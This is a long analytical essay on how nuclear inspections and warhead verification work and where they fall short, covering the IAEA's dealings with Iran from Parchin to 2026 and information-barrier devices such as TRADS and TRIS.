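The inspectors had gone to the wrong part of the complex. The IAEA acknowledged in 2011 that none of the areas it had identified from satellite images in 2005 included the suspected chamber, so the inspectors' free choice among four areas in January could not have led them to the right building. In 2012 the American analyst David Albright identified a likely building in an isolated compound more than four kilometres from the places they had visited, according to the Express Tribune's *US nuclear expert finds Iran explosive site in imagery*.

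The clean results also gave Iran an argument against further visits. An Iranian report, *IAEA counter-claim issued versus IAEA claim on Iran*, claimed that Heinonen had declared the Parchin matter closed after the two inspections. Even if he never said this, the agency had found nothing there and now had to explain why it wanted to return.

### Demolition and paving while Iran refused access

In February 2012, the IAEA asked for access to the suspected location. Iran refused, and ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no agreement on how to settle the agency's questions about possible weapons work.

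Meanwhile, satellites photographed extensive construction work. By 25 July 2012 two buildings had disappeared and Iran had moved large amounts of earth, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Phase of Suspect Activity at Parchin Site*. On 15 August a tent-like cover hid the suspected test building. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran may be cleaning nuclear site to foil IAEA* reported that Iran had also asphalted what the IAEA called a "significant proportion" of the location. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said in 2013 that the work had followed seven years of "virtually no activity". He warned that "it may no longer be possible to detect anything" (Dawn).

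The Institute for Science and International Security's *Activity at Parchin Explosive Testing Site Continues* explained how Iran could remove traces of uranium. Workers might grind down the inside surfaces, collect the dust, wash the building and then apply new materials and paint. Washing alone could carry contamination outside, so they might also dig up the surrounding soil.

Iran denied cleaning the site, and Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, argued in Arms Control Wonk in June 2012 that the satellite images did not show that it had. He said the earth-moving was outside the compound's fence, near an old dump, and that the ground beside the test building was untouched. His criticism was reasonable given the images available at the time, but within weeks new ones showed demolition inside the compound and a cover over the building. Iran's motive remained uncertain. It might have been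 hiding weapons tests, protecting conventional military secrets or renovating. Its refusal to let inspectors in before the work made these explanations much harder to tell apart.

### The sampling arrangement of September 2015

On 14 July 2015 Iran and the IAEA signed a "road-map" for resolving the agency's questions about possible weapons work by the end of the year. They also made a confidential arrangement for Parchin. The public accounts describe the following steps:

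1. The IAEA determined where to take samples, using its own written procedures and requirements for equipment.
2. Iranian staff wiped the surfaces. Video and still cameras recorded them, and satellite positioning equipment tracked the location, according to Erdbrink and Sanger (2015), in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*.
3. On 20 September Amano and his new head of safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, made a short visit to the building.
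4. By the next day, the samples were in Vienna, where the agency's experts would analyse them.

Accounts disagree about whether inspectors were present for the sampling. Western diplomats had said that IAEA experts at Parchin would oversee the Iranian technicians (Bangor Daily News' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site, IAEA says*, 2015). Iran said that its staff had taken the samples alone and handed them over later (Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site*). The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also concluded that inspectors were absent, although they had directed the work.

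Amano confirmed only that Iranians had taken the swipe samples. Diplomats said Iran had made this a condition of any investigation at Parchin, according to an Associated Press report in the Juneau Empire, *UN agency* (2015).

Two months earlier, Tariq Rauf of SIPRI had suggested almost the reverse for managed access in Iran. The IAEA would take the samples while Iran filmed the inspectors. A sealed duplicate set could stay at the agency's office in Iran in case the two sides disputed the results. That would have protected Iran against false accusations without giving it control of the sampling.

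### What the building and the samples revealed

Amano and Varjoranta found no chamber or associated equipment. They saw signs of recent renovation, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that seemed incomplete. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives.

In December, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) rejected this explanation. The samples contained no explosive compounds or precursors that would have indicated long-term storage. New satellite images supported earlier indications that a large cylinder had been at the location in the summer of 2000. The agency concluded that Iran's work since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

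The images are better evidence against Iran's account than the samples are, because the renovation could have removed traces of explosives as well as uranium. The agency found that the cylinder was no longer in the building but could not say where it had gone.

A footnote added that the samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The IAEA considered two particles too few to show a connection with the use of nuclear material. According to FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), American officials later told the Wall Street Journal that the particles probably came from past weapons work. They would fit an experiment that used natural uranium in place of the bomb core, but they could also have arrived on someone's clothes or equipment.

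The assessment covered much more than Parchin. The agency concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards without central coordination. On 15 December 2015 the Board closed its investigation of these past activities, so nobody had to establish what the building was for before the nuclear agreement took effect.

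### Who controlled the evidence

Critics thought Iran's part in the sampling broke the chain of custody, the record of who has held a sample from collection to analysis. An Iranian technician could have wiped a surface too lightly or switched the cloth. The critics also objected that Iran had spent more than three years preparing the site before anyone took a sample.

Varjoranta (2015), in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, replied that sampling had 12 main elements and that Iran had taken part in only one. The agency required continuous surveillance of the swiping, trained everyone who carried out a step, and had to start again if anything interrupted the chain of custody. It had made similar arrangements with more than 40 states. Amano, in the *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, said the agency could vouch for the samples' authenticity.

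Varjoranta's count makes Iran's role sound smaller than it was, because the swiping determines what the laboratory receives. The 40 other states are also an imperfect comparison, since he did not say how many of them had taken samples at a military site under suspicion. But the results give the agency some support, because if Iran had falsified the samples, it would have had good reason to include traces of explosives to support its story and to leave out the uranium.

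An inspector in the room, unlike a camera, could still have responded to the unusual floor, perhaps by asking for another sample, from a joint or from underneath. Amano and Varjoranta saw the floor only after Iran had taken the samples.

Iran's control over when samples were taken probably hindered the IAEA more than its control over who took them. Surveillance and seals can make it difficult to switch a swipe cloth, but they cannot recover dust that workers removed years earlier. Even if inspectors had taken every sample themselves in September 2015, they would still have been sampling a renovated building. Sampling by Iranian staff under the same cameras in February 2012 would probably have revealed more.

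### Managed access to centrifuge workshops

Iran was more cooperative where it had agreed to a specific check in advance. In November 2013 it reached an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under the deal, Iran limited its nuclear work in return for some relief from sanctions. It also gave the IAEA managed access to the workshops where it made centrifuge rotors and assembled centrifuges, to rotor stores, and to uranium mines and mills.

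Routine inspections did not cover the workshops because they contained no nuclear material. Under the accord, Iran could make centrifuges only to replace damaged ones, so inspectors needed to know how many it produced and where they went. They could check this from stock counts and records, without seeing the production drawings. The IAEA reported that the manufacturing was consistent with Iran's replacement programme. This was useful evidence about the workshops Iran had identified, but it could not rule out undeclared ones.

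In 2014 Iran also gave the IAEA managed access to its Gchine uranium mine, which the agency had suspected of supplying an undeclared programme. The IAEA found the work there consistent with Iran's declarations and concluded that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of nuclear material before 2006. Managed access helped to clear Iran of this suspicion. The agency was investigating the mine's capacity, which Iran could not easily disguise through renovation.

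### The 24-day procedure

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the wider nuclear agreement of July 2015, set a time limit for disputes over undeclared locations. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and give Iran a chance to respond. If the response was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, which started the time limit. Iran could propose another way to resolve the matter.

| Step | Days allowed | Total |
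|---|---|---|
| Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or an alternative | 14 | 14 |
| The agreement's Joint Commission consults and advises on what Iran must do | 7 | 21 |
| Iran carries out the necessary measures | 3 | 24 |

The Joint Commission's eight members were Iran, the six powers and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could prevail even if Iran, Russia and China objected. The majority could also accept a measure short of entry. The text did not exempt military sites, but requests were not supposed to be aimed at interfering with Iran's military activities.

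The 24 days did not include the initial exchange of questions, which had no time limit and would probably reveal which place interested the agency. The commission also could not physically force Iran to let inspectors in. If Iran refused to comply, another participant could start a process to restore UN sanctions, but that could take about two more months. Still, the procedure gave the agency a deadline and a way to overrule Iran's objections, and it had neither at Parchin.

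Technical experts disagreed about what Iran could hide in 24 days. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, was confident that environmental sampling would still detect work with uranium. Earlier sampling in Iran supported his view. Inspectors had found particles of enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had refurbished it in 2003 before allowing them to take samples.

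Heinonen, who had led the second Parchin visit, was more worried about small operations. A host could quickly remove equipment and then use the remaining time to replace floors, wall coverings and ventilation. Both views could be right, because they concerned different activities. A host could not dismantle a large enrichment plant unnoticed in 24 days, and even a smaller one would probably leave uranium particles. But a host could remove the instruments for explosive tests much faster, and if the tests had used tungsten instead of uranium, there might be no uranium to find.

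Parchin supports parts of both arguments. The samples taken after more than three years of building work still contained two uranium particles, too few to prove anything. The explosives chamber, a cylinder almost 19 metres long, would have been much harder to remove than the particles. Moving it would probably have required opening the building or cutting up the cylinder, and satellites might have photographed the work.

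The 24-day limit did not prevent the much longer delay at Varamin and Marivan in 2020. The IAEA had requested access to those sites under the Additional Protocol, which has no comparable deadline for resolving disputes.

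## Iran's cameras, sealed recordings and closed sites, 2021 to 2026

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never brought into force. The IAEA could no longer make short-notice visits like those to Varamin and Marivan. Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the rule on early design information. Late in 2020, parliament had passed a law to restrict inspections, after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement and reimposed sanctions. President Hassan Rouhani advised against the law, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

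The two steps differed legally because Iran had applied the protocol only provisionally but had accepted modified Code 3.1 as part of its safeguards agreement. In a report that month, the IAEA (2021) reminded Iran that it could not change the code on its own and that the agreement had no mechanism for suspending the code.

### Recording without watching

Under the 2015 agreement, the IAEA had installed cameras and other equipment at places that routine inspections do not cover, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts. Two days before the new law took effect, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iranian officials agreed in Tehran to continue monitoring for up to three months. The IAEA published a joint statement on this "temporary bilateral technical understanding". According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides did not publish the annex containing the details.

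The cameras would go on recording, but Iran would keep the recordings and inspectors would not see them. If the United States lifted its sanctions within the three months, Iran would hand the recordings over. Otherwise it would delete them, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace.

Inspectors normally use cameras because the pictures can alert them soon after something goes wrong and help maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered the items they have verified. Under the arrangement, the IAEA did without early warning in order to preserve that record. If a workshop had sent extra rotors to an undeclared plant in March 2021, the agency would not have known at the time, but the recordings might have shown it later. IAEA (2022) explained that the aim was to let the agency recover continuity of knowledge if Iran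 returned to its commitments.

The IAEA had left sealed information with the host before. Sensitive design drawings, for example, can stay at a plant under an IAEA seal, and inspectors can consult them when they visit. In Iran, however, inspectors could see the recordings only after a political decision in Washington. A seal would show whether someone had opened the store of recordings, but it could not stop Iran from deleting them.

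Iran did not carry out its threat when the three months ended. On 24 May Iran's Foreign Ministry (2021) announced a decision by the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body. Under the decision, Iran would store the data for another month and leave the equipment running, according to the IAEA (2021). The extension expired on 24 June.

Cameras need maintenance and their storage fills up. On 7 September 2021 Grossi reported that Iran was not letting inspectors service the equipment, which was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* (2021). He then flew to Tehran, where Iran agreed to let inspectors service the cameras and replace the storage media. The recordings would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides, according to a joint statement quoted by Alghadeer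 TV (2021).

Iran also suggested that saboteurs might have used the cameras in an attack that June on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, but Grossi rejected the idea. In December the two sides agreed that Iranian security and judicial officials could examine a sample camera while inspectors watched, the IAEA (2021) reported. The examination would expose no recordings and could show whether cameras of that type allowed remote access, but it could not rule out tampering with a particular camera at Karaj.

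### The missing record of centrifuge production

In June 2022 the Board passed a resolution criticising Iran's cooperation, and Iran had the cameras installed under the 2015 agreement removed. If the earlier recordings were intact, they could still show much of what happened in the workshops between February 2021 and the removal. In May 2023 the IAEA reported that it had put cameras back in workshops at Isfahan, with the recordings again kept in Iran. The new recordings could not show what the workshops had made while the cameras were gone.

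Suppose inspectors knew that Iran had 10,000 centrifuges when recording stopped. When recording resumes, Iran declares that it has built 3,000 more, and inspectors count 13,000. The count would match the declaration even if the workshops had built 3,300 and sent 300 to a hidden plant. New cameras would record every machine built from then on, but they would not show whether those 300 existed.

Inspectors could also compare purchases of carbon fibre and special steel with the declared number of rotors, examine scrap and interview workers. This could narrow the range of possible totals, but most of the evidence would come from the host, which would have had months to make it consistent. Swipe samples would be little help, because the workshops need not contain uranium.

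Even a few hundred hidden machines would matter, because Iran already had a large stock of highly enriched uranium. If each of the 300 machines did 5 kg of separative work a year, together they would do 1,500 kg. Starting from natural uranium, they would need more than three years to make a significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium. Starting from about 49 kg of 60 percent uranium, they would need to do only about 62 kg of separative work, if the leftover uranium is still 20 percent enriched:

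62 ÷ 1,500 × 365 ≈ 15 days

This leaves out the time needed to build the plant and start the cascades.

### The pages from Fordow

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is inside a mountain, so its layout would interest anyone planning to bomb it. After an inspection there on 14 May 2025, IAEA inspectors took some pages of the plant's design information questionnaire to Vienna. They should have returned the pages to the agency's working area at the plant.

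In a report that September, the IAEA called the removal an oversight that it regretted, and said it had returned the pages to the Iranian authorities on 26 May. The pages described part of the interior but, according to the agency, contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

The United States bombed Fordow on 22 June, 27 days after Iran got the pages back. In August Iran wrote that the two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement, and it withdrew their designation, the approval inspectors need to work in a country. The IAEA considered this unjustified because the incident "did not involve any breach of confidentiality".

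No public evidence connects the pages with the attack. The United States had known about Fordow for years and publicly exposed it in 2009. But the timing helps explain why Iran treated a misplaced document as a security matter. Iran also had only the agency's assurance that nobody had copied the pages during the 12 days before it got them back. The rule that sensitive papers stay at the plant depends on inspectors following it, and here they noticed the mistake too late.

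### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day before the first bombs fell, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The Board repeated the finding in a June 2026 resolution. Some reports misdate the original finding, including the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), which puts it in June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites.

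Also on 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. The agency cancelled the visit when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day. It has never inspected the plant and does not know exactly where it is. If Iran had applied modified Code 3.1, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any nuclear material it moved out of a safeguarded facility. It was hard to both protect the material and declare it, because uranium is safest from bombs when the attacker does not know where it is, and a declaration would record its location.

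The attacks lasted until 24 June and affected seven facilities that had contained nuclear material. For safety reasons, the IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, with Iran's agreement, and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law that extended the interruption by suspending cooperation with the agency until the Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

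### The Cairo agreement

In August 2025 Iran proposed a new arrangement under which the IAEA would request each inspection of an undamaged facility "on a case by case basis". For damaged facilities, Iran would send a report within a month of the arrangement's completion, and the two sides would then negotiate the next steps. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He offered to adapt inspection methods to Iran's security concerns, as long as both sides kept their existing rights and obligations.

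Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. According to a summary that the IAEA gave its Board in November, Iran would report on the bombed facilities and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time". The summary gave no date for this. At undamaged facilities, the agency would continue to announce inspections in advance. Experts would review the inspection approach for each facility. The agreement thus took account of Iran's concerns without changing its obligations.

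The agency soon announced inspections at four facilities in Tehran and others at Isfahan. At first Iran admitted inspectors to only one of them, the Tehran Research Reactor. It later let them into the other three Tehran facilities, but it did not send the report.

On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation between Iran and the agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

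The IAEA reported that by 27 February 2026 its inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once since the June 2025 attacks, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Some press reports, such as Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, omit these visits and mention only those to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

The bombed sites stayed closed. In early February the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check what was in the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been attacked and that the agency could not expect normal safeguards in the circumstances.

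The IAEA also offered to examine the design information for the new Isfahan enrichment plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the plant, although it wanted to verify the information on site immediately afterwards if possible. The two sides had not arranged this when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February and the agency stopped its inspections.

### What the IAEA cannot conclude

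The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives a total of 9,874.9 kg, of which 9,040.5 kg was in uranium hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges use.

| Enrichment | Uranium in hexafluoride | Most uranium-235 it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
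| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg. The agency says it does not know how much enriched uranium Iran has now, in what form, or where, although news reports often describe the 440.9 kg as Iran's current stock.

The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether the country has stopped enriching uranium. Security Council resolutions that came back into force in September 2025 require Iran to stop, although Iran considers their return legally void. Most importantly, the IAEA cannot conclude that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material. The Iranian news site Tabnak pointed out, when it published a condensed version of the agency's November 2026 report, that this does not prove Iran has diverted any.

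How much the agency has lost varies from place to place:

| Place | Last verification on site, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | October 2026 |
| Other undamaged facilities | February 2026 or earlier |
| Seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material | Before the attacks of June 2025 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never |
| Centrifuge workshops | None since February 2021 |

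Even full access might not account for all the uranium. Suppose inspectors entered the bombed sites and found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The missing 40.9 kg could contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost a significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombs had scattered or buried it. Inspectors could search the rubble and take samples, but they might not be able to tell a real loss from a theft that Iran blamed on the attacks.

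### The June 2026 accord and the referral

On 17 June 2026 Pezeshkian and US President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision, according to the text published in Tabnak. But the memorandum did not restore inspections in practice. The agency repeatedly announced visits to the Tehran Research Reactor and a nearby laboratory, both undamaged in June 2025, but did not get in.

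Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Eleven days later, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped carrying out its commitments and that Iran was taking reciprocal measures.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The American ambassador, speaking for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, said the resolution was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis".

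The Arms Control Association considered action by the Security Council unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it. The Board's previous referral, in 2006, led to sanctions, which were already back in force when the Board voted again. The new referral therefore gave Iran little additional reason to open the bombed sites.

### Could inspections guide another attack?

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2026 that Iran would not accept pressure to disclose details of its nuclear material while it faced attack. He asked whether inspection information could help the United States strike again, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi suggested that the IAEA wanted to inspect the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire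 : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)).

There is no public evidence that the agency intended to help an attacker, but its findings could do so. They could reveal whether bombing had left a centrifuge hall intact and where the uranium was. Confidentiality rules offer limited protection, because the agency reports to a Board on which the United States sits. Its report of 27 February 2026 described the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, and the attacks began the next day. The timing does not show that the report guided the attacks, since the traffic was visible in commercial satellite images and American intelligence probably knew about it already.

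Iran also argues that the bombed facilities are unsafe. Najafi said in September that giving inspectors safe access was "materially impossible". The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for a similar reason in June 2025, but by November 2026 it was ready to return at short notice. Iran's safeguards agreement allows restrictions in unusual circumstances, as long as the two sides promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its job.

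The disagreement is over whether Iran may stop inspections altogether when it is in danger. Najafi claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations but had not yet used it. Grossi had told Iran in February that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". The practical argument for his position is strong. A state suspected of seeking a bomb can usually point to an enemy, so if a threat were enough to suspend safeguards, inspections would stop in the countries where they matter most.

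Najafi replied that Iran was being blamed for a disruption its attackers had caused (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025). The attacks weaken the case for accepting inspections, since Iran had admitted inspectors to Fordow only weeks before the bombing. But they do not explain why Iran ended inspectors' checks at its centrifuge workshops in 2021, or why it later kept inspectors out of undamaged facilities they had visited after the first attacks.

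Some of Iran's conditions for inspections would not protect its sites. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said on 29 November 2026 that the IAEA could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Grossi had said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wanted the agency to condemn these attacks specifically. A condemnation might restore some trust, but it would not make the uranium harder to find or bomb. Eslami insisted that the closure was a wartime security measure, not an attempt at secrecy.

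At the Board meeting on 18 November, Grossi said the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. He called for "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). In October, he had suggested that the two sides revisit the Cairo agreement.

As one such step, Iran might first report the quantity and form of its uranium and keep a record of the exact locations in Iran under joint seal, as it did with the recordings in 2021. The IAEA would then have a figure to check, but could not verify it until inspectors saw the uranium. A long delay would again give Iran control over evidence that the agency needed.

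Bushehr shows that Iran can accept inspections during a conflict. Attacks in the spring of 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, but inspectors returned in June and again in the autumn. The plant's location is public and its fuel is low-enriched and Russian, so an attacker would learn little from an inspection there. In October inspectors were preparing to verify the plant's spent fuel before its planned move to a new storage site in 2027.

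## Confirming a nuclear warhead without revealing its design

Iran wanted to hide where its uranium was, whereas a nuclear-armed state under a future arms control treaty might have to bring inspectors an object whose whole design is secret and convince them that it is a real warhead.

Past treaties mostly avoided this problem. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, relied on inspections of missiles, bombers and other delivery vehicles (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*). A missile silo is large and stays in one place, but a treaty that also covered warheads in storage, or required states to dismantle them, would need a way to identify each warhead.

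Suppose a state agrees to dismantle 1,000 warheads and delivers 1,000 sealed containers. If 200 of them hold fakes, the state keeps 200 warheads that the other side believes are gone. Inspectors cannot open the containers, but radiation passes through the walls. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detailed spectrum would show inspectors what the warhead contains, but it would also reveal part of the design. The state wants to protect this information for its own security, and the NPT forbids it to help other states build nuclear weapons.

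Inspectors under the earlier INF and START treaties brought their own radiation detectors. START inspectors could use them to confirm that an object was not nuclear, which revealed little. Confirming that an object is a warhead is much more sensitive. The usual solution is an information barrier, which releases only an agreed answer, much as the OPCW's restricted mode does for chemical samples.

### Attributes and templates

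An information barrier can check a warhead's attributes, which are properties the two sides agreed on beforehand. In 1999 Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed a portable device of this kind called TRADS. According to *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007), the device checked whether an object contained more than a declared mass of plutonium and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was typical of weapons. The display showed only "yes", "no" or "failure".

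Attribute tests are fairly easy to cheat because the host knows the thresholds and therefore, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, knows exactly which fakes will pass. Seager warned that the mass threshold might have to be considerably lower than the real mass. If warheads contained 4 kg of plutonium and the threshold were 2 kg, a host could remove almost 2 kg from each. Over 1,000 warheads, that would be nearly 2 tonnes, or about 250 significant quantities. The host could also submit rough slabs of plutonium that have the right mass and composition but would not work as a weapon.

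The alternative is a template, the recorded signature of a reference warhead. The device compares later items with the template, so the two sides do not need to agree on what defines a warhead. A template can also distinguish one type of warhead from another.

| | Attributes | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the object contain enough plutonium of the right grade? | Does its radiation match the reference warhead's? |
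| Needed beforehand | Agreed thresholds | A genuine warhead of each type |
| Secret kept between inspections | None, if the thresholds are public | The recorded signature |
| Ways to cheat | Remove plutonium above the threshold, or supply it in a useless shape | Imitate the radiation, or supply a fake as the reference |

A template is harder to cheat, but its reliability depends on the underlying measurement. Heavy metals absorb much of their own gamma radiation, so a detector outside the warhead mostly registers material near the surface. A host might be able to remove plutonium from the interior without changing the signature much.

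*Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier* proposes placing a sheet of polyethylene in front of the detector to capture some of the neutrons from the warhead. The hydrogen in the sheet then emits gamma rays at a known energy, and the strength of this signal rises with the amount of fissile material. In computer simulations, a test that combined this signal with the shape of the gamma spectrum and the total count rate distinguished a valid item from various fakes.

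### Inside the Trusted Radiation Identification System

Sandia developed its best-known template device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), in 2000 and 2001. TRIS followed a system that Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, has used since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in their containers. TRIS needed extra protection for its data because it was meant for use in front of foreign inspectors, whereas Pantex had no need to hide the data from its own staff.

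Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe how it works:

1. A sodium iodide crystal about 5 cm across detects gamma rays, and an analyser sorts them by energy. A small thorium source inside the detector provides two known energies for calibration.
2. The "red" side of the processor, which handles secrets, receives the spectrum. It adds up the counts in a few broad energy bins and subtracts the background radiation.
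3. The red side compares the result with the stored template.
4. It sends a whole number to the "black" side, which looks up the corresponding message and shows it on a small hand-held display.

Seager's table lists 16 energy bins, while the original paper gives 17 channels, possibly because one bin covers two separate energy ranges. Using so few bins helps protect sensitive information, because broad bins blur the fine detail in the spectrum.

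The system has to allow for differences between genuine warheads of the same type. The tolerance is 1 percent for the bin containing uranium-235's main gamma ray and 20 percent for the bin for americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. The software ignores two bins, one because it is too sensitive to calibration errors and the other because its signal varies too much between plutonium items.

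The matching rule combines the differences in all the bins into one number, called the reduced chi-square. It is roughly the average of this quantity:

(measured count − template count)² ÷ expected variance

If the result is below 4, the item matches. An item would therefore pass if every bin differed from the template by slightly less than two standard deviations. It would also pass if 13 of the 14 bins in use differed by one standard deviation and the last by 6.5, because the average would be (13 + 42.25) ÷ 14 ≈ 3.9.

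The two sides of the processor are separate computers, divided by a steel plate about a centimetre thick, that communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Before any secret data enter the device, the two sides can exchange the codes and keys needed to check the software and the template. Once a measurement begins, only the numbered messages can pass, so a fault on the black side cannot release the spectrum.

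The template, whose contents the inspector never sees, is on a button-sized memory chip that plugs into the red side. To prevent anyone from swapping the template, the device signs it digitally. It makes the signing key from two random numbers, one from the host and one from the inspector, so neither can recreate the key alone. The key disappears when the power goes off. At later inspections, the device uses a matching public key to confirm that the template is the original.

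### How both sides can trust the same device

The host must check that the device does not leak secrets, which is called certification, and the inspector must check that it works as designed and shows genuine results, which is called authentication. These checks conflict because the inspector would like to take the used device home and dismantle it, but it might still contain traces of the measurement. The host therefore keeps the device, which gives the host a chance to rig the next inspection. The host might, for example, add a hidden instruction to show "match" whenever the operator presses the keys in a certain order.

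Seager and colleagues considered protecting the host's secrets the more important requirement, so the host would supply the equipment. TRIS gives the inspector two main ways to check the equipment. In one, the inspector enters a number of his or her choice, and the device combines it with its software to calculate a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The hash must match the one from an identical device whose software the inspector knows to be correct.

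The inspector can also scan the welded steel case in about ten minutes with a probe that induces electric currents in the metal. The crystals in each weld form a random pattern that identifies the case. The scan can also reveal holes that someone has drilled and plugged, even if they are invisible.

These checks make tampering harder but do not rule it out, because the hash covers the software but not the chips that run it. A rigged chip could calculate the right hash from a clean copy of the software while running different software.

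The inspector can also use random choice to check the hardware. Suppose the host delivers ten supposedly identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes the other nine home to dismantle, which is safe for the host because those nine have never measured a warhead. If the host has rigged one device, the inspector has only a 10 percent chance of picking it for the inspection. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector takes at least one of them home. This works only if dismantling a device would reveal the rigging and the host cannot alter the chosen device before the inspection.

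Open and simple designs make it more realistic to search equipment for hidden functions. Sandia gave inspectors access to all of the source code for TRADS, which meant avoiding proprietary commercial software. A Princeton group built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor far simpler than modern chips. The 6502 is also unlikely to contain a hidden function for cheating, because it was made before anyone planned to inspect warheads with it.

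Even so, nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier by 2020, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). The United States had once certified one for use on a classified object while Russian visitors were present, but the Russians had no means of checking the device, so the demonstration met only the host's needs.

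### Finding the first genuine warhead

Template devices show only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass and real warheads will fail. Inspectors therefore need at least one warhead they can trust, sometimes called a "golden" warhead by researchers.

Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors could make an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site and select a warhead from a missile on active duty. A state has a strong reason to keep real warheads on these missiles because it relies on them for deterrence. Inspectors could reduce the remaining risk of being deceived by choosing several warheads, since a fake would not match the genuine ones. If one in ten deployed warheads were fake, the chance that three random choices were all fake would be about 0.1 percent.

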